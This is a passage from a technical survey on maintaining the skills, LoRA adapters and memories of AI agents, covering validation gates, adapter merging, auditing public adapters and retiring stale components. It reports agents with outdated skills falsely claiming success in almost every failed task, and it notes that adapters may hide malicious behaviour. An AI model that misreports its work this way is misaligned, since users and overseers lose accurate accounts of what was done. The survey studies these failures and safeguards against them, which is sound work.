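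To find out what had been lost, the researchers had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's text into items, such as a list entry or a block of code, and counted how many of the ten skills contained each item. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten survived, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none, so the models were more likely to drop what they would not have written themselves. Restoring the lost items that appeared in none of the ten recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on SkillsBench, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4.

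Thirty blind rewrites are an extreme case, since an agent like Hermes usually has a conversation that suggests what to change. But even a single rewrite causes a large loss, and requests to shorten or tidy a skill often come with no feedback. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* describes the same pattern, in which a revision looks reasonable but lowers performance. An edit should therefore be treated as a new candidate, and its reviewer should see a list of what it removed. Sometimes no rewrite is necessary. When Guo and colleagues left the expert's text unchanged and only marked the items that the model would not have written, pass rates rose by 4.8 points on average.

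Testing edits before they enter use appears to work. In SKILL.nb, each workflow step must pass one check before it runs and another afterwards, and a repair enters the repository only after validation. El Hattami and colleagues had SKILL.nb and two other systems repair failed workflows. SKILL.nb recovered 72.9% of the failures, with a regression rate (how often an update broke something that had worked) of 4.2%. The other two recovered 63.0% and 58.0%, with regression rates of 15.0% and 17.0%. The three systems differ in many ways, so a second experiment gives better evidence about the checks. On 258 hard tasks, removing the checks from SKILL.nb raised the regression rate from 3.3% to 18.6% and cut the success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%.

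*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches tests to each skill and carries them from one version to the next. A program derives the tests from the skill's past successes and failures. Some tests check the answer, some check the steps, and some check for known mistakes. In the paper's example, an edit gives a document-search skill a better ranking method but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers still match whenever the documents contain no duplicates, so only a test of the steps reliably exposes the fault. Across the paper's experiments, the method raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered it on new ones by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

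The tests must not change to suit the edit. When Yi and colleagues froze the tests during repair, the rate of admitted versions with regressions was 9%, compared with 24% when the program could see the candidate while writing the tests. However, a new skill has no history to derive tests from, so their system admits it without these tests. A gate like SELM's would provide the missing check.

### Whether a validation gate is enough

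The argument for relying on a gate is that if the system keeps only changes that raise the score on tasks it hasn't trained on, the library should improve or stay the same, however poor the drafts are. This assumes that the score stays accurate, that it includes everything that matters, and that the tested combination is the one in use.

Repeated testing on the same set makes the score less reliable. If an agent solves each of 50 test tasks with a probability of one half, a candidate that changes nothing will still beat the current version's score 46% of the time by luck. If the system drafts twenty such candidates and keeps the best, the winning score will overstate the true success rate by about 13 percentage points on average. Real agents are more consistent than this, which reduces the error, but many real test sets are smaller, which increases it. A worked example in *SkillBoost* (2026)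 uses 35 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The starting skill got 8 right, and guessing would get 7 on average.

The usual remedy is a final test set that the system doesn't use for selection, which SELM has. With continuous use that set also becomes less reliable, so the maintainer has to keep adding new tasks. Another remedy is to require a minimum improvement. To keep the chance of any false admission among the twenty candidates to 5%, that minimum would have to be about 28 points on 50 tasks, or 6 points on 1,000. A small test set can therefore support only a few decisions. El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Because they chose their thresholds after trying many, their statistical bound is a cautious filter and doesn't guarantee anything about later use.

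Limits on how a component is drafted also help. The repair instructions in *SkillEvoReg* (2026) forbid the model to add answers or task identifiers, though a model can ignore this instruction. A program also checks that the model changed only the files it had permission to change, and the model can't bypass this check.

Rare harms are harder to detect. If a skill causes a serious error once in 1,000 uses, a test of 100 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Average scores make this worse, because a skill that solves five more tasks but deletes one customer's records still scores higher. According to Yi and colleagues, if the tests are sound and cover a share c of the old tasks, one accepted edit can lower average performance on those tasks by at most 1 − c. They estimate coverage at 71% to 89%, which implies a maximum loss of 11 to 29 percentage points.

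The maintainer can better address that gap by rejecting any component that fails in certain ways, whatever its gains elsewhere, and by writing tests specifically for dangerous actions. Closing it with more tests of the same kind would take a lot of work. To guard against harms that nobody has thought of, the maintainer has to limit what the component can do, for example by withholding permission to delete records during the trial. A reviewer who reads the script may also notice a dangerous command that no test triggered.

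A component's gains can also disappear when it is combined with others. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, first telling them to load the curated skills, then letting them choose, then mixing in irrelevant skills. Performance dropped substantially over this progression, although the right skills were always available. On hard command-line tasks, Liu and colleagues found that giving the agent its whole self-written library produced average gains of 3.3 points and losses of 6.7. When a separate step first picked a few relevant skills, gains and losses were both 6.0, so the two cancelled out. A library built beforehand from related tasks did much better, with gains of 15.3 points and losses of 2.0 after selection.

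Testing the whole library, as SELM does, only partly solves the problem, because a selection set will cover only a fraction of the possible combinations. SELM loads three skills per task from a library of up to 30, which allows up to 4,060 trios. Yi and colleagues also warn that changing several skills at once can break something even when every skill passes its own tests. A maintainer can reduce the problem by admitting one change at a time, keeping the library small and repeating the with-and-without comparison during the trial, when the candidate runs beside the components that users have.

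## Adapters and other components made of weights

A reviewer can read a skill before admitting it, but can't tell what an adapter does by reading the numbers it consists of. Controlling an adapter depends on knowing what it adds to the model and whether anyone can remove what it added.

### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to produce its output. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes

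h = Wx + sBAx,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins.

W contains d × k numbers, while the adapter contains only r(d + k). In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a typical matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, the adapter for that matrix has 4 × 24,576 = 98,304 numbers, one for every 1,536 in W. Adapting two matrices in each layer produced a 35 MB file, compared with 350 GB for the whole model. At that size, a maintainer can archive every version of an adapter, so saving storage is rarely a good reason to delete one.

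### Three degrees of separability

An adapter kept in its own file can be removed exactly. The server adds sBAx during the calculation without altering W, so omitting that term restores the original model bit for bit. Separate files also let one server offer many adapters on a single base model, and *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a server designed to serve thousands of them.

The alternative is to merge the adapter by computing W′ = W + sBA once and storing the result. The model then runs as fast as it did without the adapter. Hu and colleagues note in the LoRA paper that subtracting the adapter recovers W. This requires a copy of the adapter, because W′ alone isn't enough to work out what the adapter added.

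Rounding can also make subtraction inexact. Computers store weights at limited precision, so a merge rounds each sum to the nearest value the format can hold. Suppose the format holds only whole numbers and an adapter adds 0.6 to a weight of 10. The sum is 10.6, which rounds to 11. Subtracting 0.6 then gives 10.4, which rounds back to 10. Subtracting a single adapter usually restores the original weight in this way, although it can fail where the spacing between storable values changes. Subtraction is less reliable when the system added several adapters before rounding. If two adapters each add 0.3 to a weight of 10, the sum is again 10.6, which rounds to 11. Subtracting one of them gives 10.7, which rounds to 11, but the correct weight with only the other adapter is 10, rounded from 10.3.

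Rounding can damage the adapter more than the base model. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained a small adapter for a model with 120 billion weights. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring storable values, and only 2.6% of the weights changed after merging. Rounding removed 66% of the update, measured by its overall size, and 93% when the researchers merged the same adapter into a compressed version of the model with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. They then rounded the weights at every training step, so that each step tested the model they would release. This raised the score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 60.7% to 69.1%. An adapter trained on the same data without this rounding lost most of its gain once merged.

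A test of a separate adapter therefore doesn't cover the merged version. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared both versions of 51 trained models. Under a standard that had been set beforehand, the merged version had to give the same answer as the separate one on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and stay within two percentage points of it on three main measures. Only 3 of the 51 met that standard. Users can sometimes see the difference too. In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging an adapter into a video model changed a dinosaur's appearance, a girl's hairstyle, where the two stood and when a burst of butterflies appeared.

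If training continues after a merge, no one can cleanly remove the adapter. Later training starts from the merged weights, so the adapter influences every later change, and subtracting its update, sBA, removes only the original addition. To undo its influence, the maintainer has to restore the weights from before the merge and repeat the later training without the adapter. The same applies to whatever an agent learned before it retrained its own base model.

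### Deciding whether to grow

Progressive neural networks added a column of layers for every task, whether or not the task needed one. Dynamically expandable networks, which Jaehong Yoon and colleagues described in 2017, added units only if retraining the existing ones left too much error, and then removed any surplus units.

Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, make this decision for whole adapters. Their system, LiteLoRA, learns a series of image-classification tasks. After t tasks, the total change to a weight matrix is

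U_t = β_1ΔW_1 + β_2ΔW_2 + … + β_tΔW_t,

where ΔW_i is the adapter for task i and the gate β_i is 1 or 0.

When a new task arrives, the system freezes the earlier adapters, sets the new gate to 1, and trains a new adapter together with the final layer that assigns labels. It then freezes those too and, for one pass over the data, trains only the single number that controls the gate. A penalty pushes the gate toward 0, while errors on the task push it toward 1 if the earlier adapters can't perform the task alone. The system keeps the new adapter if the gate ends at 1; if it ends at 0, the system permanently discards the adapter and uses the earlier ones for the task.

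LiteLoRA kept 5 to 8 adapters on a benchmark with ten tasks. On two benchmarks with twenty tasks each, it kept 6 to 14 and 6 to 7. It was 0.1 to 1.6 points more accurate in all nine comparisons with a method that kept every adapter, so many adapters were evidently redundant. However, it forgot more of the earlier tasks in four of those comparisons.

Which adapters are redundant depends on the order of the tasks and on the penalty setting. On one benchmark, the system kept 6 adapters with one task order and 14 with another. On the ten-task benchmark, it kept all ten adapters when the penalty was set to 0.01 and only one when it was set to 0.1. The penalty setting should be under change control, since altering it changes what the system will learn from then on.

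The gate is also narrower than the validation gate in SELM, which scores a whole skill library on separate tasks. The adapter gate measures whether the new task needs the adapter, but it can't check whether the adapter harms performance on earlier tasks because the system no longer has their data.

Discarding a new task's adapter because earlier ones were enough creates a dependency that the files don't show. If task 6 relies on the adapters for tasks 1 to 5, retiring the adapter for task 2 may break task 6. The record should therefore list which adapters were active when the gate closed. Dieudonné and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a later task might need something only the discarded adapter had learned. Keeping rejected adapters and marking them as retired would solve this with little storage, about 1.5 MB per adapter at the sizes in their experiments.

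An archive is fully useful only if it keeps the original files. *COLA* (Mandivarapu, 2025) saves space by compressing each adapter into a short code and discarding the original. A second network reconstructs the adapter when it is needed for a task. The reconstruction performs almost as well, but it is a different file with a different hash, so the original's test results don't strictly apply to it.

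### Grouping adapters in GLAM

*GLAM* (Testa, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) limits growth by merging adapters instead of rejecting them. The system trains an adapter for each new task while the earlier ones stay frozen, then assigns the new adapter at random to one of five groups. It sets the smallest 20% of the adapter's weights to zero and merges the rest into the group's single adapter, using a running average in which every adapter counts equally.

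After 50 tasks, GLAM reached 84.7%, 71.0% and 73.7% accuracy on three image benchmarks, while the best competitor on each reached 77.6%, 61.5% and 73.0%. Some of the lead comes from retraining GLAM's final layer after each task to correct a bias toward recent classes, rather than from grouping. The competitors ran without that step, and without it GLAM scored only 62.5% on the third benchmark.

Grouping adapters brings these savings but makes tasks harder to remove separately. With 50 tasks in five groups, retiring one group removes about ten unrelated tasks, because tasks are assigned to groups at random. Removing a single task from a group is harder still. The average of two rank-16 adapters generally has rank 32, but GLAM keeps each group at rank 16, so the stored group is presumably an approximation from which one adapter can't be cleanly subtracted. GLAM also trained later adapters with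 that group in place. The practical way to remove one task is to keep every original adapter, rebuild the group without that task's adapter, and retest everything trained afterwards.

Adapters can be combined without this loss. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) places the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices, so that their product exactly equals the weighted sum of the adapters. Averaging the Bs and the As separately would introduce unwanted products, such as the first adapter's B multiplied by the second's A. GLAM uses the same method to join its five groups in its last step, so whole groups can still be separated, but not the tasks within them. A maintainer who records which columns and rows came from which adapter can later remove one. However, each added adapter increases the rank and therefore the file size.

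### Libraries that keep every adapter

*GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of adapters that grows as the system takes on new tasks. The library began with 28 public adapters for text tasks and 22 for tasks with images. For each new task, the system searches the adapters' written descriptions, trains a new adapter starting from the closest match, and adds it as a new entry. The entry names the task, the adapter it started from and the base model it fits, so anyone who finds a fault in an adapter can look up its descendants.

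GRAFT also shows that an adapter can sometimes be moved to another base model. The researchers ran the same text through two related models and calculated a linear map between their internal signals. They applied this map to the adapter's A matrix before training the adapter on the new model. Compared with starting from scratch, starting from an existing adapter raised average accuracy by 1.17 points on ten text tasks and 2.13 points on five image tasks. The map accounted for about 0.66 points of the text gain in the one task order where the researchers tested it separately. The gains are modest, and the two models share an architecture and a vocabulary. The moved adapter also needs its own tests because it has had further training.

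*WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose among adapters during a task. The researchers trained separate adapters for planning, searching and writing, and gave the agent tool calls to load and unload them, using at most one at a time. On eight benchmarks, mostly of web research and questions that require several sources, the agent averaged 43.2% when it chose the adapters itself and 45.5% when the software prescribed their order. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 42.8%, and the best method of merging the three adapters gave 35.7%.

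A separate experiment showed why keeping the adapters apart helped. When the researchers trained one shared adapter on the three abilities in sequence, the initial gain in writing shrank by about half, even though the shared adapter was as large as the three separate ones combined.

The researchers later added a fourth adapter, for writing code, which raised scores from 26.5% to 29.0% on one science benchmark and from 40.0% to 40.5% on another. They also replaced the writing adapter with a better one without changing any bits in the planning and search adapters. The agent's behavior may still change after such updates, because a new entry on the list may affect which adapter it picks. Shi and colleagues leave open how many adapters an agent can reliably tell apart. In these experiments, people trained and admitted every adapter, and the agent decided only which one to load.

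### An audit of public adapters

People have uploaded hundreds of thousands of adapters to public sites, and a system could download and merge them as easily as its own. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) set out to measure how much a model forgets when someone merges several adapters in sequence. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found that they had to inspect the adapters first.

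Their audit checks that the base model named in the adapter's configuration file is exactly the one in use, and that the adapter's norm exceeds 1.0. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes the adapter makes to the weights, so it measures the size of the whole update.

Two of the six candidates failed. One, advertised as a specialist in code, had a norm of 0.02 and changed practically nothing. The other had a norm of about 46, but its maker had trained it on Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Its public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file correctly listed Llama 3 as the base.

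To see how common such problems are, the researchers randomly sampled 80 adapters from search results for two base models. Only 6 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had a norm near zero. Many of the 41 probably work well on the base model they list, so the result is a better measure of how often a search returns an unsuitable adapter than of how many adapters are defective.

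The researchers then merged the four adapters that had passed, which covered mathematics, code, general language and medicine. They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In a later rerun, they added the rejected adapters to show what each one did.

| Adapters merged into the model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% |
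| Four audited, full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Four audited, half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| Rerun: four audited, full strength | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| Rerun: the same four plus the near-empty adapter | 61.2% | 47.6% |
| Rerun: the same four plus the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| Rerun: original selection, two audited and both rejected | 49.1% | 40.2% |

Naive merging, which adds every adapter at full strength, lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval even after the audit. In a rerun on GSM8K, the original selection lost 21.7 points and the audited four lost 9.2, so the audit removed more than half of the apparent forgetting. Nearly all of that difference came from the one adapter made for the wrong base, but without the audit a researcher would have attributed it to the merging method.

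The audit didn't make merging safe. Halving the adapters' strength restored the GSM8K score, but the HumanEval score stayed 6.7 points below the unmodified model's. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain.

An adapter could pass the audit without being useful. On its own, the mathematics adapter raised the score on a harder mathematics test by one point but lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points. Each adapter, like each skill, still needs a comparison of the system's performance with and without it. Aharon and colleagues also point out that their checks would not catch an adapter with a hidden malicious behavior.

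A quick behavioral test cannot replace the check on the base model. On ten short prompts, the Llama 3 adapter changed the model's output about as much as the sound adapters did, and the damage appeared only on the full benchmark. The size check needs a threshold suited to the case. The adapter that Sandha and colleagues trained had a norm of about 0.12, so it would have failed a threshold of 1.0, yet it improved a much larger model by 8.4 points. When the norm is very small, it is better to compare outputs than to reject the adapter automatically.

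### Eviction from a server's cache

A server with hundreds of adapters can't fit them all in the memory of its graphics processor (GPU), so it keeps some there and moves others out. When this memory is full, the open-source server SGLang by default removes the adapter that has gone longest without use, according to its documentation, *LoRA Serving*. An operator can have it remove the adapter that was loaded first instead, or can pin an adapter so that it stays.

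This is eviction, and it affects only speed. The server has to load the adapter again before it can answer the next request that names it, but the answer is the same as before. The adapter stays in the active set throughout, because the system can still load it. An adapter is retired only when the server refuses requests that name it.

The software's terms make it easy to confuse approved adapters with loaded ones. In vLLM, another widely used server, the *model manager* keeps one cache of "registered" adapters and another of "active" ones, where "active" refers to an adapter's place in memory, not its approval. An auditor who lists only the adapters in GPU memory will miss approved ones that aren't loaded at the time, and may report a retired one as gone even though the next request would load it again.

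Explicit commands come closer to retiring an adapter. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* documents separate commands to load, list and unload adapters. But the unload command acts on a single worker, which may be one of many running copies of the server. To retire an adapter, the maintainer has to unload it from every worker, remove it from the settings that load adapters at startup, and block anyone from loading it again without approval. The ledger should record the decision to retire the adapter, while routine evictions belong in a performance log.

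### What a rollback record must hold

An adapter's file is not enough to restore a system to an earlier state, because the adapter's effect also depends on the base model and on how the software applied the adapter.

| Item to record | Why a restoration can fail without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the base model | The adapter may load onto a similar model and damage it, as the Llama 3 adapter did |
| Hash of the adapter file | The name may now refer to a newer version |
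| Scaling factor | The same matrices may act at a different strength |
| Routing rule | The right adapters may load for the wrong requests or in the wrong sequence |
| Order and method of merging | The same adapters may produce different merged weights |

A hash of the base model is necessary because the usual configuration file identifies the model only by name. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that its software reads this name and fetches whatever model the name refers to. Aharon and colleagues published hashes of both the base model and the adapters so that others could check they had the same files.

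An adapter's record should give the scaling factor as a final number, because software calculates it in different ways. Some programs divide a setting called α by the rank, and others divide it by the square root of the rank. The adapters in *Open Vision Banana* have rank 64 and a scaling factor of 8, calculated with the square root. Software that used the other formula would apply them at one eighth of the intended strength without reporting an error.

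The routing rule determines which adapter handles which request. In WeAct, the same three files scored 45.5% when the software chose among them and 43.2% when the agent did, so restoring the files alone would not reproduce the result.

For merged adapters, the record must include the order in which they were merged, the strength of each, any trimming, and when the system rounded the weights. The order hardly matters when adapters are simply added, but methods such as GLAM train each adapter on top of the groups that exist at that moment, so a different order produces different adapters. After subtracting a merged adapter, the maintainer can compare the hash of the result with the recorded hash of the base. If they differ, the subtraction was not exact, and the maintainer should reload the base from a saved copy.

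## Retiring components that are unused or out of date

A component is unused when the system hasn't loaded it for a set time or number of tasks. It is out of date when it was correct but something it depends on has since changed. A usage log is enough to detect unused components. To detect out-of-date ones, someone has to compare the component with the software, service or person it describes.

A procedure for restoring a database from a backup may go unused all year and still be correct, while a component in daily use may be wrong. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar service and then renamed one field from `attendees` to `guests`. Agents that had scheduled a meeting before the change often kept writing `attendees`. The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored a meeting without participants, and the agent told the user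 it had scheduled the meeting.

In another part of the experiment, the meaning of a number changed (priority 1 went from highest to lowest, for example) and the documentation didn't explain the change. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed in most tasks, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failures. The problem appeared with memory files and skills as well as with conversation history.

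These figures show that a stale component can cause harm without producing an error message. A system that counts uses will also rate such a component as valuable. The figures don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because Xu and colleagues made their services accept outdated requests without an error.

Other grounds for retiring a component require measuring results. For example, *Beyond Gain* (2026) proposes retiring a skill once the model no longer needs it.

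### Hermes Agent's inactivity rules

The curator in Hermes mainly handles skills that go unused. It records when the agent last viewed, loaded or edited each skill. Under the current defaults in Nous Research's documentation, a skill becomes "stale" after 14 days without use, and Hermes archives it after 30. A stale skill may still be correct, and it stays available and becomes active again if the agent uses it. An ordinary program makes these changes without a language model. It runs only when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours, so Hermes may archive a skill a week or more after its thirtieth day without use.

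The periods used to be longer. In a test described in CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the status command showed 30 and 90 days. The October 2026 documentation lists 14 and 30 days in its settings, but two later passages still give the old numbers. A skill needed every two months would have stayed in use under the old defaults but is now archived between uses. Users who never set their own values presumably got the shorter periods in an update. A baseline should include these settings because they determine which skills remain active.

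Hermes exempts a skill that the agent has never used from archiving until the skill is at least 14 days old because, in Nous Research's words, "zero uses is absence of evidence". Hermes probably counts such a skill as idle from its creation. If so, this grace period matters only to users who set the archiving period below 14 days, since the default is 30 days.

The curator also skips any skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the user has paused the job. Without this exemption, a job that runs every quarter would lose its skill between runs. The curator likewise skips skills that a user has pinned or whose ownership flag rules out automatic maintenance.

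Hermes archives a skill by moving its whole folder into an archive, and records the move in its ledger. The user can restore the skill with one command, and Hermes keeps archived skills until the user runs a separate purge. A wrong decision therefore does little harm, which makes such a crude rule easier to justify. However, the archive is a subfolder of the skills folder, so an agent with general file access could presumably still read the archived skills.

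Calendar days are a poor measure of disuse when the agent itself isn't running. Under the documented rules, Hermes could archive every unprotected skill when it next starts after a user's five-week holiday. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead removes a skill after five consecutive iterations in which the agent didn't select it, so time when the agent isn't running doesn't count. But every iteration counts, whether or not the skill was relevant to it. That is reasonable for a system that starts each task with an empty library and fills it with skills for that task. A general assistant with the same rule would lose its skill for tax returns after five unrelated requests. It would be better to count only tasks that met the skill's applicability condition, provided the system could recognize them reliably.

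### Copilot Memory's citations and expiry

GitHub Copilot Memory combines a time limit on stored facts with a check for staleness. The agent checks a fact by rereading the cited lines of code in its current branch. If the code contradicts the fact or the lines no longer exist, GitHub encourages the agent, through its instructions, to store a corrected version. If the code still supports the fact and the fact is useful, the agent should store it again with a new date.

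GitHub (2026) first announced that Copilot's stored facts would expire automatically after 28 days. Under GitHub's current documentation, this limit applies only to unused facts, and the timer may reset when Copilot successfully checks and uses one. Loading a fact into the prompt does not by itself reset the timer. In Hermes, by contrast, loading a skill counts as use even if the skill is no longer correct.

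Each check takes only a few file reads, and GitHub's engineers found no significant delay in their tests. Besides the test with planted false memories, they ran another after filling the memory with an unusually large share of facts from abandoned branches. Copilot's code review still improved by 3% in precision (the share of its comments that were correct) and 4% in recall (the share of problems it found).

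GitHub then ran A/B tests, giving memory to some users and withholding it from others. With memory, the merge rate for pull requests was higher, and positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77%. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). But both tests compared memory with no memory, so they can't show how much the citations or the 28-day limit contributed.

A stale fact can pass the citation check, so GitHub went further than the evidence when it switched the feature on by default for individual subscribers and stated that "stale or inaccurate context is never used". Suppose Copilot has stored the fact that three files must contain the same version number, and a developer adds a fourth file that needs it too. The three cited lines are still correct, so the agent confirms an entry that is now incomplete and may renew it for another 28 days. The check is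 weaker still for user preferences. Their citations may include quotations from the user, but these don't show whether the user still wants the same thing.

### What stale skills cost and how well repair works

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists staleness among the maintenance problems that have received little systematic study. Soatto (2026), in *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, compared agents' reuse of skills before and after the environment changed, in four task settings with two models. After the changes, some skills that had been helpful lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raised the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases the agents completed as many tasks as before, but the skills saved less work. The damage depended on which details were outdated and whether the agent could make up for them from what it observed.

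Soatto also tested a remedy called selective maintenance. The system keeps checks from successful runs and replays them later, without calling a model, to detect changes that nobody has told it about. When a result differs, the system determines whether the difference conflicts with the skill. If so, it repairs the affected part and validates the repair, or rebuilds the skill if a local repair isn't enough. Compared with continued use of the stale skill, maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 points and cut the number of steps by up to 37%. These are the best cases, and they don't show how much better a repaired skill is than no skill.

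How well agents with learned skills perform on a changed website also depends on the kind of change. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tested several methods by which agents learn skills for using websites. One of them, ASI, completed 53.7% of tasks on the original sites, 41.8% on updated versions and 15.8% when the updates also interfered with carrying out the steps. Changes to what the agent perceived lowered the methods' average success from 41.0% to 35.2%, while changes affecting execution lowered it to 18.7%. Some of this decline may have occurred because the changed sites were harder for any agent, with or without old skills.

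Monitoring every link and version number that a skill mentions causes false alarms, because many of them don't matter. For example, an out-of-date version number may stop a skill from working if it is in an installation command, but is harmless in a comment. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor that uses a model to identify the details a skill depends on and then checks only those. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, whereas simple checks that didn't filter details this way had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard missed about one in four real changes, even with the best model and a list of what had changed. In a study of 49 real skills without such a list, 86% of its reports were correct by a conservative count.

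Knowing exactly what is broken makes repair much easier. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a model repaired a stale skill in one attempt 78% of the time when told which assumption had failed, and 10% when told only that the skill was stale. For simple replacements, however, a repair only had to include the new value in the text and leave out the old one to count as a success.

Repairs that involve many files are harder. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six agents a set of skills for a software project and the full list of code changes in its next release. The researchers chose 105 releases that each made some of the skill text obsolete, with a median of 92 lines. If G is the set of obsolete lines and R is the set of lines that the agent changed or removed, the score is

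F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|),

which falls both when the agent misses obsolete lines and when it changes valid ones. The six agents averaged between 29.9% and 69.7%. Some of the errors came from leaving affected files untouched, and others from rewriting too much.

A repaired skill needs the same tests as any other edited skill before it enters use. A stale skill can be worse than none, so it is safer to retire the old version until the repair passes, unless a test shows that the old version still helps.

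### A procedure needed once a year

Suppose an agent has learned how to switch a company's payment service to a backup site, which the company needs about once a year, when the main site fails. Hermes would archive the skill after about a month, so it would be missing from the agent's list during the next failure. A person could restore it, but only if they remembered it existed. Copilot's rule would delete the skill after 28 days, and the rule of five iterations might remove it within a day.

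Waiting longer before removing an unused skill doesn't help much. If the failures it handles happen at random, once a year on average, the chance that the next one comes after a waiting period of T days has ended is e^(−T/365). That is 92% for 30 days and 78% for 90 days. Reducing it to 5% would take a waiting period of about three years, during which the library would also keep almost every unneeded skill.

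Exempting a skill from the clock adds only one line to the skill list. But someone has to recognize beforehand which rarely used skills are important, and an exempt skill can still go out of date. If changes that break the procedure also occur at random about once a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one within a year. The agent may then follow a faulty procedure in an emergency, which could be worse than working out a new one.

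A scheduled drill, in which the agent carries out the procedure on a test site, can reveal such a change earlier. If the company holds a drill every quarter and fixes whatever it finds, the chance that the procedure is broken at a random moment falls to about 12%, or about 4% with monthly drills. The company has to pay for the test site, the agent's running time and someone to supervise, and make sure that a drill can't affect real payments. A drill also misses any difference between the test site and the real one. In Hermes, the scheduled job that runs the drill would also exempt the skill from archiving. Between drills, a program could check individual assumptions every night at little expense, such as whether the backup server responds.

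A check at the time of use takes no work until the procedure is needed, and it can catch changes made since the last drill. How much work it takes then depends on what the agent has to check. Copilot reads a few lines of code, but when Xu and colleagues had agents inspect the stored result after each change, the number of model calls more than doubled. During an outage, the extra time prolongs the failure, and the documents needed for the check may be on the site that is down. Inspecting the result is also too late if the step can't be reversed. And the agent can't check a procedure that a time limit has already removed.

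A specific check works better than a general warning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, telling agents that a service had changed barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation helped only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. But when the researchers wrote an agent's history to include one checking step, the agent usually copied that step too and avoided most of the harm. Writing a check into the skill itself might work the same way, although a skill differs from a history.

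An exemption, quarterly drills and a check before each irreversible step are together worth the effort for the payment procedure. A skill that formats a monthly report needs none of them, because the user can restore it with one command if Hermes archives it by mistake.

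## Retiring components that make results worse

A skill that is up to date and used daily can still make an agent's results worse. The maintainer can find such a skill only by comparing results with and without it. Builders of rule-learning programs ran into the same problem in the 1980s.

### Minton's utility rule

PRODIGY was a program that solved planning problems, such as stacking blocks or scheduling jobs in a workshop, by searching through possible steps. It derived control rules from its own attempts and used them to decide which steps to prefer or skip next time. The rules were logically correct but could slow the program down, because it had to test whether each one applied. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that such knowledge should be kept only if its cumulative benefits outweigh the total time spent testing whether it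 applies.

The version of the program in Minton (1988), *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, estimated both sides for every rule:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching.

PRODIGY discarded a rule when testing it took more time than it saved. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, applies at 5% of decisions, and takes 15 milliseconds to test at every decision. It saves an average of 10 milliseconds per decision, less than the 15 spent testing it, so PRODIGY should discard it even though it helps every time it applies.

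According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on the system, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those it ran two to three times as fast, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf also noted that ineffective rules dilute the savings credited to good ones, so the program can rate both wrongly. This weakness returns in the systems of 2026. *COMPOSER*, a response to PRODIGY's shortcomings, defined a rule's utility relative to the planner that would receive it, and adopted a rule only if it would very probably improve that planner.

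Learning classifier systems breed large populations of condition-and-action rules and delete some to stay within a fixed population size. XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, picks the rule to delete at random, but is more likely to pick one if many other rules cover the same situations. Later versions are also more likely to delete a rule whose fitness is far below the population's average, but only after the rule has been used a minimum number of times, often 20. This minimum is an early example of an evidence floor, the number of uses a component must accumulate before the system may judge it.

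A useless PRODIGY rule cost only time. A bad skill can also make a language model give a wrong answer.

### Library drift and the Ratchet experiment

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, define the problem for skill libraries. Let S_t be the active set after t rounds of learning and p_0 the pass rate without any skills. Library drift occurs when

E[pass rate | S_t] < E[p_0]

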